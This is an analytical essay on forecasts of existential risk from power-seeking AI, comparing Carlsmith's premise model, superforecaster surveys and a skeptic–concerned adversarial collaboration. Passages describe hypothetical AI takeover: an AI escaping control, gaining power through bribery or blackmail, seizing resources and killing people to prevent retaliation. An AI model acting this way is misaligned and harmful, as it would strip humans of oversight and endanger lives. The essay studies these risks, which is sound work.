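Modest disagreements about individual premises also compound. Lifland and Garfinkel differ by at most a factor of five on any premise, but their totals differ by a factor of 74. Across the twelve reviewers, the mean total is about 17% and the median is 2.75%. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means are misleading when uncertainty about conditional probabilities covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

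### Which premises matter across a whole group

The method extends from pairs to groups. Each premise's share of the group's spread is the covariance between the logarithms of people's answers for that premise and the logarithms of their totals, divided by the variance of the logarithms of the totals. The shares add up to 100%, though one can be slightly negative if people with low totals tend to give that premise a higher probability.

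The next table applies this to the products of people's answers. The reviewers are the eight who answered all six premises, apart from the philosopher David Thorstad, whose total of 0.00002% would outweigh the rest. The superforecaster group leaves out one who gave disempowerment a probability of zero and one who left a premise blank.

| Premise | Share among 8 reviewers | Share among 19 superforecasters |
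| --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 20% | 0% |
| Incentives | 2% | −2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 25% | 3% |
| High-impact failures | 17% | 45% |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 33% |
| Catastrophe | 11% | 21% |

The reviewers disagree about several premises. If Thorstad were included, alignment difficulty and disempowerment would account for most of the spread, because he put them at 0.1% and 0.5%. Among the superforecasters, high-impact failures and disempowerment account for 78% of the spread. The figure is still about three quarters without the two superforecasters whose premise probabilities multiply to an extremely low number.

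These groups are small and aren't random samples, but the data pair each person's beliefs with their estimate, which the tournament's group medians could not do. Among these superforecasters, AI expertise wasn't associated with greater worry. The ten whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts had a median overall estimate of 0.15% in 2022, compared with 0.35% for the eight others who gave a single number.

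People can enter the same doubt under different premises. An anonymous software engineer among the reviewers expected warning shots and feedback to prevent high-impact failures, and gave that premise 10% and disempowerment 90%. Aschenbrenner gave them 65% and 20%. Both were optimistic about people correcting mistakes, and multiplying each reviewer's two figures gives similar results, 9% for the engineer and 13% for Aschenbrenner. It is therefore safer to treat the two premises as a single question about whether misaligned systems that people are tempted to deploy would end up taking power.

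### Whether powerful agents get built

Among the superforecasters, expecting powerful agents was barely correlated with a high total estimate. The correlation between the logarithms of their timelines answers and their totals is 0.01, though with 19 people the margin of error is about 0.45 either way. For the disempowerment answers, the correlation is 0.76. Some positive correlation would be unsurprising in either case, because both answers are among those multiplied to get the total.

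A low probability on the timelines premise limits the overall estimate. The philosopher David Wallace gave that premise 10%, so his overall estimate could not exceed 10% on this argument, and it was 2%. The overall estimate can also be low when the timelines probability is high. An anonymous academic computer scientist was more than 99% sure that APS systems would become feasible but still put the overall risk below 0.001%.

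The premise also requires less than the arrival of general AI. In May 2023 the superforecasters gave a median probability of 80% to APS systems by 2070, but only 40% to AGI by the same date. Carlsmith notes that the definitions allow both answers, though he is unsure whether they justify such a large difference.

Most people accepted that there would be incentives to build such systems, but the wording of this premise also leaves room for dispute. In a later online discussion, one commenter thought existing spending on AI agents already showed that the incentives exist, and offered to bet on it. Another stayed at 90% to 95% because, by the time anyone can build an APS system, a system that narrowly misses the definition might be more competitive, for instance one with no accurate model of what it would gain from power. This commenter thought such systems could still take over.

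### Where the superforecasters and Carlsmith part

The superforecasters' final medians were higher than Carlsmith's 2021 figures on timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. Those three premises alone would have made them about twice as worried as he was. They were less worried overall because of what they expected to happen after deployment.

Multiplying the respondents' median estimates for each premise gives 0.2%, about 1/25 of Carlsmith's product. The disempowerment premise accounts for 65% of that gap, high-impact failures for 30%, and the catastrophe premise for 27%. The first three premises together contribute −22% because the respondents' medians for them are higher overall than Carlsmith's estimates. Since this calculation uses medians instead of one person's answers, it may not match any respondent's actual views.

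Disagreement about whether AI could overpower humanity therefore accounts for the largest part of the gap. The catastrophe premise is different because it concerns how bad permanent disempowerment would be. Carlsmith regards this as largely a matter of ethics, and says he is less inclined to defer to forecasters about it. Aschenbrenner gave the premise 50%, partly because he thought the values of uncorrected AI systems might turn out better than human ones. Because of this premise, two people could agree on every event up to 2070 and still give different overall estimates.

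The exercise changed Carlsmith's view only a little, because he didn't find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive and had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower estimates than his.

### Does multiplying push estimates down?

Critics accept that the chance of several things all happening is the product of their conditional probabilities, but they think people supply the wrong numbers. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* warns that people's probabilities tend toward the middle of the range, so splitting an event into more stages can make it seem less likely. Someone who gives each of six premises at most 80% can't reach an overall estimate above about 26%. The six probabilities would have to average about 93% to reach the 65% that AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave as his overall estimate.

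People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate a later one. Suppose a jar holds jelly beans of a single colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance that the first six beans are all blue is one in three, because if the first is blue, the rest must be too. Someone who treats each draw as an independent one-in-three chance gets one in 729. Similarly, in Carlsmith's argument, if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, people are probably handling AI badly, so a forecaster should raise the chance of disempowerment.

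Carlsmith took these worries seriously and restated his argument in three premises. He assigned 65% to the premise about timelines, 35% to the one about alignment difficulty, and 20% to the systems then disempowering people on a catastrophic scale. The product was again about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he was used to the six-step version and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

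In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares (2021) gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He thought even that was too low, partly because he had not fully allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy. Shortening the argument evidently did not bring him and Carlsmith to agreement. About 55% of the gap between their estimates comes from the last step, 35% from alignment difficulty and less than 10% from timelines.

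In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole is also risky, because it can hide how many things must be true for the claim to hold. The blogger niplav (2024) defends the method more generally, calling splitting questions "unreasonably effective" despite good arguments against it.

Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether the product of their step estimates differed from the estimate they would have given directly. Comparing the group's medians is not a good test of this, because the product of the medians can be higher or lower than the median of the individual products. In May 2023, the median direct estimate was 1%, about five times the product of the medians, which seems to support the critics. In September 2022, the median overall estimate was 0.3% and the product was 0.9%, which suggests the opposite.

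Individual answers are more useful. Most respondents' overall estimates match the product of their answers to the separate premises, and when the two differ widely, the overall estimate is usually higher. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. One superforecaster gave 5% overall with answers that multiply to 0.007%, and another gave 15% with a product of 0.4%. These cases fit the criticism that multiplying premises lowers estimates. But the two superforecasters may have answered the later premises without assuming the earlier ones were true, which would make their products far too small.

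Superforecasters also gave a higher figure when the question had fewer steps. In May 2023 they gave a 6% chance that loss of control of AGI would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. Multiplying this by their 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4%, compared with their 1% for Carlsmith's argument. The 2.4% figure covers an extra 130 years, which explains some of the difference, and perhaps all of it.

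### Premises chosen to fit a total

Most people's products may closely match their totals because they started from the total. A respondent who already believes the risk is about 1% can adjust six uncertain numbers until they multiply to 1%, perhaps without noticing. The premise shares would then show where that person found it easiest to put their doubts, and those doubts might have played no part in producing the estimate.

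These surveys can't rule out that people chose a total first and then fitted the premises to it, because each person supplied both together. Carlsmith sensibly tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions, so they aren't independent measurements. People with similar totals gave very different estimates for the premises, which suggests that they at least had different scenarios in mind. The arguments in Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's reviews fit their lowest answers, though people can find reasons for a number after choosing it.

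### Routes that skip a premise

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because some of them would not require every premise. Developers might accidentally deploy a misaligned system that nobody found attractive to deploy, or build one out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives. A system that doesn't meet the APS definition might also seek power.

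Some critics would reverse the structure, so that survival rather than catastrophe requires every condition to hold. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must all hold for catastrophe, with a later one by Soares, in which any of several conditions is enough. If six conditions are each 80% likely, the probability of catastrophe is 26% when catastrophe requires all six and 74% when survival does. A person who gives moderate answers to every question can therefore end up with a low or a high estimate, depending on which structure the questions follow.

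*A model-based approach to AI existential risk* describes a discussion whose participants agreed that Carlsmith's model leans toward optimism but didn't think the remedy was a model that leans toward pessimism. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a related model built from layers of protection. He argues that even for someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another, the relations between the layers make the probability of doom higher than it first seems.

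Respondents who tried to account for the missing routes found that they added little. Carlsmith would have raised his original 5% by a percentage point or two. Lifland went from 30% to between 35% and 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, including those unrelated to power-seeking. Adjustments of that size barely change the gap between Lifland and Garfinkel.

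## When AI becomes powerful, and whether it could overpower humanity

Both groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected AI to exceed humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. Rosenberg and colleagues specified that AI would need at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never".

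The typical skeptic expects AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work this century, but expects people to stay in charge for about another 350 years. The Forecasting Research Institute says this gap needs more research. Its preliminary explanation is based on participants' written reasons and three follow-up calls with skeptics.

Displacement need not be a disaster, and some participants said they might not mind it. The concerned group's median date implies about even odds of displacement by 2045, but their median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was only 20%.

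A rough calculation suggests that the dates could explain only part of the disagreement. Suppose the chance of displacement is the same every year, and that AI can cause an existential catastrophe only after displacing people. Someone whose median date is 2450 then gives displacement about a 12% chance by 2100, and someone whose median date is 2045 gives it about 91%, which is nearly eight times as high. The groups' catastrophe estimates differ 167-fold, so the remaining factor of about 21 would have to come from beliefs about what AI does once it is in charge.

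The skeptics probably expect the yearly chance to start low and rise as AI improves. If so, the dates explain more of the gap, but they would explain all of it only if the skeptics put the chance of displacement by 2100 at about half a percent.

### What each group expects this century

At one participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also ran a survey on long-term outcomes. The table gives the median probabilities for 2100. "Powerful AI" means AI that passes the 95% mark, and well-being is the average score, out of 10, that people in the median country give their own lives.

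| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People deliberately use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction that nobody intended | 0.01% | 3% |
| AI, or people using it, more than halves the population without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
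| Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly through human misuse | 4% | 2% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly without human intent | 2.5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI built but not widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| Powerful AI not built | 10% | 12% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because the median on each row can come from a different person, and the table omits "other".

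The concerned group were in some ways more optimistic than the skeptics. They gave the best outcome almost three times the skeptics' probability, and that outcome would be a huge improvement, since the median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022. They also gave lower probabilities than the skeptics to both outcomes in which people survive but live badly. They expect AI to change the world drastically, for better or worse, whereas the skeptics gave their highest probability to a world in which people feel roughly as they do now.

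The two groups differ most on AI intentionally causing extinction, where the concerned group's median is 800 times the skeptics' before rounding. For extinction through human misuse of AI, it is only 18 times the skeptics'. If the skeptics' only doubt were about how hard it is to kill everyone, the two ratios should be similar, because both routes require it. They probably also doubt that an AI would want to do it, or that it could escape human control. The concerned group thought an AI was 24 times as likely to cause extinction deliberately as people using AI were, while the skeptics thought people were slightly more likely to.

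Limited deployment explains very little of the disagreement. Subtracting the chances that powerful AI is never built or never widely deployed leaves about a 70% chance of its wide use for the skeptics and 84% for the concerned group, a ratio of 1.2.

The survey then grouped the six bad outcomes: the three kinds of extinction, the halving of the population, and the two kinds of very low well-being.

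| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The bottom row gives the 30% and 40% estimates that make the groups look so close over a thousand years. Those estimates cover both a broader outcome and a longer period, and the top row helps separate the effects of the two changes. Broadening the outcome while keeping the 2100 deadline cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates from 167 to 4.6, and extending the deadline then cuts it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, broadening the outcome increases the gap from about 20 to 27, and extending the deadline then reduces it to 10.

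The concerned group's low figures after 2100 suggest that they expect the outcome, good or bad, to be settled by then. The skeptics see the 22nd century as more dangerous than this one. Even for this century, the skeptics' 7.6% is more than 60 times their estimate of existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's 35% is less than twice their own estimate of it. The skeptics think AI could do great harm, but they expect the harm to stop far short of extinction.

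### Why the skeptics expect people to stay in charge

The skeptics' first reason is that AI will still need people for some work after it passes the 95% mark. Self-driving cars took a long time to cope with rare situations, and some skeptics expect a similar "long tail" of important tasks. An AI that depends on people for those tasks would have trouble doing without them. Some concerned participants thought this dependence would be brief, because human-level AI could do AI research faster and more cheaply than people and would soon improve itself well beyond that level.

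The skeptics see robotics as another obstacle because they think an AI would need physical abilities to gain power over physical resources. They expect capable robots to arrive later than AI that reasons well, citing Moravec's paradox, which holds that physical skills that come easily to people are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. Ash, one of the skeptics (all participants' names here are aliases), was wary of extinction scenarios partly because machines are hard to keep running. Quentin, from the concerned group, replied that an AI could act through people, including by bribery or blackmail, and could do much of what it needed through computers alone.

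But people who doubt that robots will soon be capable do not always give low estimates of catastrophe. Flint, a skeptic, gave a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI system with general robotic abilities will be able to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. Yael, a concerned participant, gave 33%. Flint's catastrophe estimate would stay at 1.1% either way, while Yael's would be 21% if it happened and about 16% if it did not. Flint and Yael are only one pair, but Rosenberg and colleagues chose them because the question mattered about as much to each as it did to the typical member of their group.

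Skeptics also pointed to the time it takes to put a new technology to use. Ash argued that any product that will be widely available in 2030 should already have a consumer market. Blake added that old technologies often last longer than predicted because people are attached to them. Quentin called this delay the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point. It would give people more time to notice dangers and respond, but it mainly lowers the risk of catastrophe by a given date rather than the eventual risk. James, a skeptic, said their view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, which fits the skeptics' higher estimates for dates after 2100.

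Many skeptics also expected AI to remain a tool, with effects more like the internet's. Others imagined that AI would pursue its own goals but stay under the control of human institutions or other AIs, or that people and AI would gradually merge.

Stella, from the concerned group, argued that most stories of extinction assume an AI much smarter than every other agent, including other AIs. This is a stronger assumption than an AI much smarter than people. If progress is smooth, many AIs of similar ability but different interests might prefer to uphold existing institutions. Stella did not find this fully reassuring, because someone will eventually build a system that pursues an unlimited goal, and a system that is safe only because its makers limited what it can do might be unable to stop that one.

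Finally, an AI would need both a reason to kill everyone and the ability to do it. Blake observed that people kill the cockroaches in their homes, but nobody has tried to kill every cockroach on earth. Several concerned participants thought the AI would not need to care about people to have a reason. It might want the resources people use, or it might destroy their centres of power to prevent retaliation and then have no reason to keep the survivors alive.

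Gus, a skeptic, put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected some other skeptics would find this high. Gus's overall estimate of existential catastrophe was only 0.5%, so most of Gus's optimism came from the other steps in the argument. The superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's premises likewise accepted that people would build powerful systems but doubted that those systems would take over.

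### How much of the gap is about survivors

The groups' median estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years were 1% and 32%. On a log scale, this gap is about two thirds as large as their gap on existential catastrophe. If they disagreed only about whether a few people would survive, they should nearly agree on this question.

The skeptics' answers to the two questions imply that about one in eight such disasters would become an existential catastrophe, and the concerned group's answers imply about five in eight. These fractions are approximate, partly because an extinction could take longer than five years. Riley, a concerned participant, thought that a system misaligned enough to kill 60% of people would probably not care about sparing the others. But even if the skeptics were persuaded that nobody would survive such a disaster, their median estimate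 of existential catastrophe would rise only to about 1%.

Even that 1% may overstate how likely they think AI is to overpower people, because the figure covers any disaster that would not have happened without AI technology developed after 2022. Blake gave 1.5%, partly because they expected AI to be so widespread later this century that it would be involved in almost any disaster on that scale, short of an asteroid strike. A nuclear war that AI helped cause would probably count, even though AI would not have taken control of anything.

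### RAND's report and a reply

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its national security work, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, RAND's researchers concluded that AI could cause human extinction but that this would be extremely difficult. They thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to kill everyone and considered pandemics a bigger threat. They called for stronger safety measures and planning rather than a shutdown of AI research.

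In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an opinion article in Scientific American, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) argues in part that an event has to reach every group of people to cause extinction, so even an enormous disaster can fall far short. He says that pandemics and nuclear war are more real and tangible concerns to him than AI doom.

This supports the skeptics on the last step, killing everyone. It gives much less reason to doubt that AI could kill most people or permanently take power from them. "Extremely difficult" also doesn't specify a probability, and how much the difficulty matters depends on how capable the AI is.

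*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replied to RAND's report a month later. In the discussion of that reply, one commenter argues that losing control to an AI would make extinction far easier, because whoever controls a population can do what they want with it. The AI could also take billions of years, since people would probably never regain control. If this is right, the important question is whether AI could take control, rather than how hard it would be to kill everyone while people are still in charge.

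Blake had also asked in 2023 why an essentially immortal AI would rush, but took this as a reason to doubt that extinction would come quickly. A moderator replied, admitting it was speculation, that an AI might hurry because the resources within its reach shrink as the universe expands, or because people could build a rival. Blake and the comment on RAND's report can both be right, since a patient AI could take control this century and leave people alive well past 2100. The collaboration's definition would not count that as an existential catastrophe by 2100, so someone who expects it could give a very low estimate and still think humanity is doomed.

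### Rapid growth and sudden jumps

People might also disagree about catastrophe because they disagree about how suddenly AI will change the world. Rosenberg and colleagues asked skeptics and concerned participants how likely it is that, by 2070, the world economy will grow more than 15% in a single year, measured from its previous peak. The skeptics' median was 2%, with answers from 0.1% to 11.2%. The concerned group's median was 43%, with answers from 15% to 75%, so every concerned participant gave a higher figure than any skeptic did.

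Across all 22 participants, these forecasts correlated with the estimates of existential catastrophe at r = 0.72, the fourth-highest of any question in the study. But the groups did not overlap on catastrophe either, as every skeptic's initial estimate was 3% or below and every concerned participant's was 4% or above. Much of the correlation could therefore come from the difference between the groups. If the concerned group's growth forecasts had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 points, which is plausible for eleven answers over that range, r would be about 0.6 even if the two forecasts were unrelated within each group.

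The participants disagreed on whether rapid growth would be a bad sign. Ten would raise their estimate if it happened, eight would lower it and four would not change it. In the concerned group, five would raise it and six would lower it. Among the skeptics, five would raise it, two would lower it and four saw no connection.

The table shows four people's answers. The last column gives each person's overall estimate, recalculated as if they accepted the other group's median growth forecast and kept their other beliefs.

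| Participant | Chance of such growth | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Overall estimate | Overall, with the other group's growth forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vincent (concerned) | 35% | 60% | 13.9% | 30% | 15% |
| Stella (concerned) | 52% | 1% | 19.8% | 10% | 19% |
| Ash (skeptic) | 2% | 0.5% | 0.09% | 0.1% | 0.27% |
| Dean (skeptic) | 11% | 0.7% | 1.04% | 1% | 0.89% |

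Adopting the skeptics' view of growth would halve Vincent's estimate and nearly double Stella's. Ash and Dean would both stay below 1% even if they adopted the concerned group's view. Whether people expect explosive growth therefore distinguishes the groups very well, but it cannot by itself explain why these individuals' estimates differ.

Vincent thought economically useful AI and AI that could end the world probably have a lot in common, so explosive growth would mean the dangerous kind was close. Stella relied partly on the fine print, which excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Growth of 15% would then mean people had learned to control extremely capable systems, and a catastrophe would require their methods of control to fail later. Xander, also in the concerned group, reasoned that people who had lived through such a year would already have survived the arrival of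 very powerful AI. For the concerned group, this question was the most informative in the study, but learning the answer would be expected to push a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant further apart.

There was much more agreement on whether a sudden gain in efficiency would be a good or bad sign. The question was whether, by 2030, the computation needed to match the best performance on a leading test in some major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a single month. Nearly everyone considered this a bad sign, because it would probably mean that AI had found extraordinary ways to improve itself.

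The concerned group's median probability of such a jump was 16.5%. If 2030 passes without one, their estimate of catastrophe would fall from 25% to about 23%. A single person with those figures would have to raise their estimate to about 35% if the jump did happen. The median skeptic's estimate would barely change either way, so almost all of the expected narrowing of the gap between the groups would come from concerned participants becoming slightly less worried if there is no jump.

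## Base rates against step-by-step arguments

People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about catastrophe because they start from different assumptions. In their 2023 adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why skeptics and concerned participants disagreed. The fourth was that the two groups differ on things more basic than AI, such as what kinds of evidence to trust. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. When the concerned participants drew on history, they thought of what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

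### How a comparison class sets the starting number

A base rate drawn from a long record is hard to dispute. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of natural plagues, for which centuries of data suggest a rate of about 25% per century. That implies about a 20% chance by 2100, which a forecaster can then adjust for modern medicine.

No such record exists for machines smarter than people, so a forecaster has to choose a set of past events to count, called a comparison class or reference class. Suppose one forecaster counts 77-year periods of human history, because 77 years is the time from the 2023 study to 2100. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or about 3,900 such periods, and have gone extinct in none of them. Another counts major new technologies, and a third counts species of large mammals that met humans for the first time. A record with no disasters doesn't prove that the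 chance is zero, so all three use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second.

The counts of technologies and mammals below are invented. The last column gives each forecaster's estimate after all three see the same evidence about AI and agree that this evidence is ten times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not.

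| Comparison class | Extinctions in the record | Starting chance | After the same evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 77-year stretches of human history | 0 of 3,900 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Major new technologies | 0 of 50 | 2% | 16% |
| Large mammal species meeting humans | 50 of 100 | 50% | 91% |

The three forecasters agree about everything they have learned about AI, yet one ends up at 0.3% and another at 91%. To bring the first forecaster to even odds, the evidence would have to be about 3,900 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe, expressed as odds, is only about 200 times the skeptics' median. Different starting points could therefore produce the whole gap between the groups, but this arithmetic is not evidence that they did.

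Forecasters who use base rates can also start from very different estimates. The first two forecasters both rely on a record with no extinctions, but their starting estimates differ by a factor of 75. The record of human survival is itself a little suspect, because nobody could look back on a history in which humanity had died out.

A forecaster who can't choose between reference classes might average them. Someone who weights the mammals at 10% and human history at 90% starts at about 5%, because the mammals' much larger figure accounts for nearly all of the average. To start as low as the skeptics' median of 0.12%, they would have to weight the mammals at about 0.2%. Wesley, a concerned participant, wrote similarly in the 2023 study that conflicting reference classes "should at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points".

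Skeptics can resist that conclusion without dismissing the parallel with animals, because the number depends on which animals people resemble. Claire, a skeptic, pointed out that humans mostly leave ants alone. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether it would matter if an AI could kill everyone with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint, another skeptic, said it would matter, and Claire thought people might get rid of ants too if doing so took so few resources.

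Pascal then estimated under what conditions extinction would become so cheap. Pascal thought this unlikely if AI raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years, to about 66 times its original size, without radically new technologies. Pascal thought it fairly likely if AI did something equivalent to raising output by 30% a year for more than 30 years, to more than 2,600 times its original size. In this exchange, a step-by-step argument about costs helped the participants decide which comparison to use.

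### What the participants wrote

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would keep surviving alongside something smarter than they are.

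In a survey at the end of the project, three of the eleven skeptics said their main disagreement with the concerned participants was that extinction would require a long chain of specific events, and such chains rarely happen. Concerned participants tended to think that survival would require the long chain. Teshi, a concerned participant, called the two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". Carlsmith's model and Soares's differ in the same way.

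Some skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments about the future. Blake thought that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", except where the theory is firmly based on something like mathematics. Gus had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to conclude that they deserve strong skepticism.

Wesley didn't accept that the case for extinction was long or hard to understand. As Wesley saw it, people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

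Both sides also drew on the history of computing. Teams in the 2022 tournament summarized their members' reasons. Some forecasters with low estimates pointed to a long record of AI predictions that hadn't come true. Some with higher estimates used the record of the machines themselves, extrapolating the growth in data processing over the previous 78 years.

In 2023, Riley, a concerned participant, cited near misses with nuclear weapons and the poor response to climate change as reasons to doubt that governments would control AI. Kim, a skeptic, argued purely from theory that the more powerful an AI is, the less it needs to exterminate people, so the systems most able to do it would be the least likely to try. No base rate supports that argument, since nobody has built such a system. Concerned participants and skeptics may therefore differ more in which historical cases and theories they find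 convincing than in whether they use history or theory.

### Wesley and Blake look for the source of their disagreement

Wesley and Blake discussed their starting points on a call. Wesley compared humanity to a driver whose accelerator is stuck and whose engine keeps getting more powerful. Someone forecasting from the record would say that the driver hasn't crashed so far and will probably carry on. Wesley thought the important question was whether the situation was stable.

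Blake wouldn't have been surprised by a catastrophe at some point, but objected that Wesley was predicting one before 2100. That period is a tiny part of human history, and Blake suspected that people focus on it because it roughly matches a human lifetime.

Both groups expected powerful AI this century, so the danger from it would not be spread evenly over history. This weakens the argument that a disaster is unlikely because the window is short, which assumes that disasters are equally likely at any time. Blake's own estimates weren't spread evenly either. Blake gave about 0.2% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and mentioned a figure of 4% for extinction by 2200 on another forecasting platform. At a constant yearly risk, 0.2% by 2100 would grow to only about 0.5% by 2200. The two questions may have had different wording, but Blake apparently expected the danger to rise considerably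 after this century. A base rate for human survival can't explain that rise, so it has to come from beliefs about AI, such as when it will become dangerous or how long it would take to kill everyone.

Wesley then asked Blake to imagine that a far more intelligent alien species had arrived and wanted an atmosphere that would poison people. If Blake still expected humanity to survive, they disagreed about how hard people are to kill. If Blake was terrified, they needed to discuss whether AI would be like the aliens. Wesley agreed that only something extraordinary could end humanity, and thought a more capable species would be extraordinary enough.

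Blake did not rule out either answer. Blake thought existing safeguards looked insufficient and future ones would probably be "haphazard and partially effective". Wesley couldn't see how these views led to an estimate of around one in a thousand.

The moderator suggested that Blake was giving most of the probability to outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley asked why people should survive in 99% of those outcomes. If someone rearranged all the atoms in the universe at random, most of the arrangements would contain no living people, so not knowing what will happen is not in itself a reason to expect survival.

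That is a good reply to anyone who thinks complexity is automatically reassuring. But random arrangements of atoms are a poor model of unforeseen events, since humanity has survived every unforeseen event so far. So how safe the unknown looks depends on which comparison class one chooses. Wesley thought most of the gap between their forecasts came from this difference in starting points, including whether complexity makes survival easier or harder.

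### How strong the evidence is

Support for the fourth hypothesis comes mainly from researchers reading what participants wrote and said. Rosenberg and colleagues left a detailed analysis of worldviews out of the project. They say these beliefs "seem more common" in one group, but give few counts.

The evidence also comes from only two small groups, which the researchers selected based on their estimates, so it shows little about individuals. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and starting from a base rate is standard in that kind of forecasting. Their training may have given them a preference for base rates that wasn't the reason for their low estimates of AI risk.

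Many of the quotations come from a survey question that asked for the best arguments on each side, so they are poor evidence of what the people who wrote them believed. Blake, a skeptic, summarized the concerned group's case by writing that skeptics were "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates". Stella, from the concerned group, summarized the skeptics' case by writing that long arguments with vague concepts and no direct evidence are often wrong. These answers are good evidence that the groups understood each other.

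The lack of convergence is another argument for the fourth hypothesis. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, yet neither group moved much toward the other. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that people who disagreed only about facts about AI would change their minds when they learned a new one. But they acknowledge that the discussions provided little new evidence about what AI will do. People who disagreed only about what AI will be like in 2080 would therefore also have had little reason to change their minds.

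Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that there was significant evidence for the fourth hypothesis. He connected it with how people's estimates for different dangers were correlated in the 2022 tournament, which might reflect how fragile they think the world is. Those correlations are about individuals, but someone who thinks the world is fragile can still rely heavily on base rates.

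Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the strongest believers in AI risk were extreme only in their long-range forecasts. Different starting assumptions could explain this if recent data keep people's near-term forecasts similar, but so could different views about AI in the distant future.

### Whether anyone has measured reliance on base rates

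No published study appears to have scored how much each person relies on base rates and correlated the scores with catastrophe estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the public data and code from the 2023 study, lists participants' conditional forecasts by alias and group. To test the fourth hypothesis, someone would first have to score the written rationales, preferably without knowing the writers' estimates. In a group of eleven, a correlation of zero would still have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.6. The 2022 tournament had many more people, but its team summaries combine the views of several forecasters.

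The closest work is *Why They Disagree*, in which Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and conclusions. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic.

Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47. We would expect a difference in this direction if worried people were more willing to trust long arguments, but it is less than half a premise. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue their case more fully on this podcast. The number of premises also doesn't measure the length of a chain, because several premises can support a conclusion independently. Yann LeCun, for example, gave three separate arguments for one optimistic conclusion.

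The study classified premises as facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. Within a topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix, but these categories don't distinguish base rates from other facts. LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. The study used language models to infer that Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligent AI is effectively impossible, was relying on the fact that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely. Both premises appeal to a historical record and count as facts in the study, although they support opposite conclusions. The study also classified conclusions by attitude, so it could not relate the premises to each speaker's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

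### Which starting point deserves more trust

The strongest evidence for base rates comes from short-range questions. On some of these, forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a formula that assumed no change. Karger also says that in earlier tournaments, ordinary people could forecast as accurately as experts in some fields, and perhaps more accurately.

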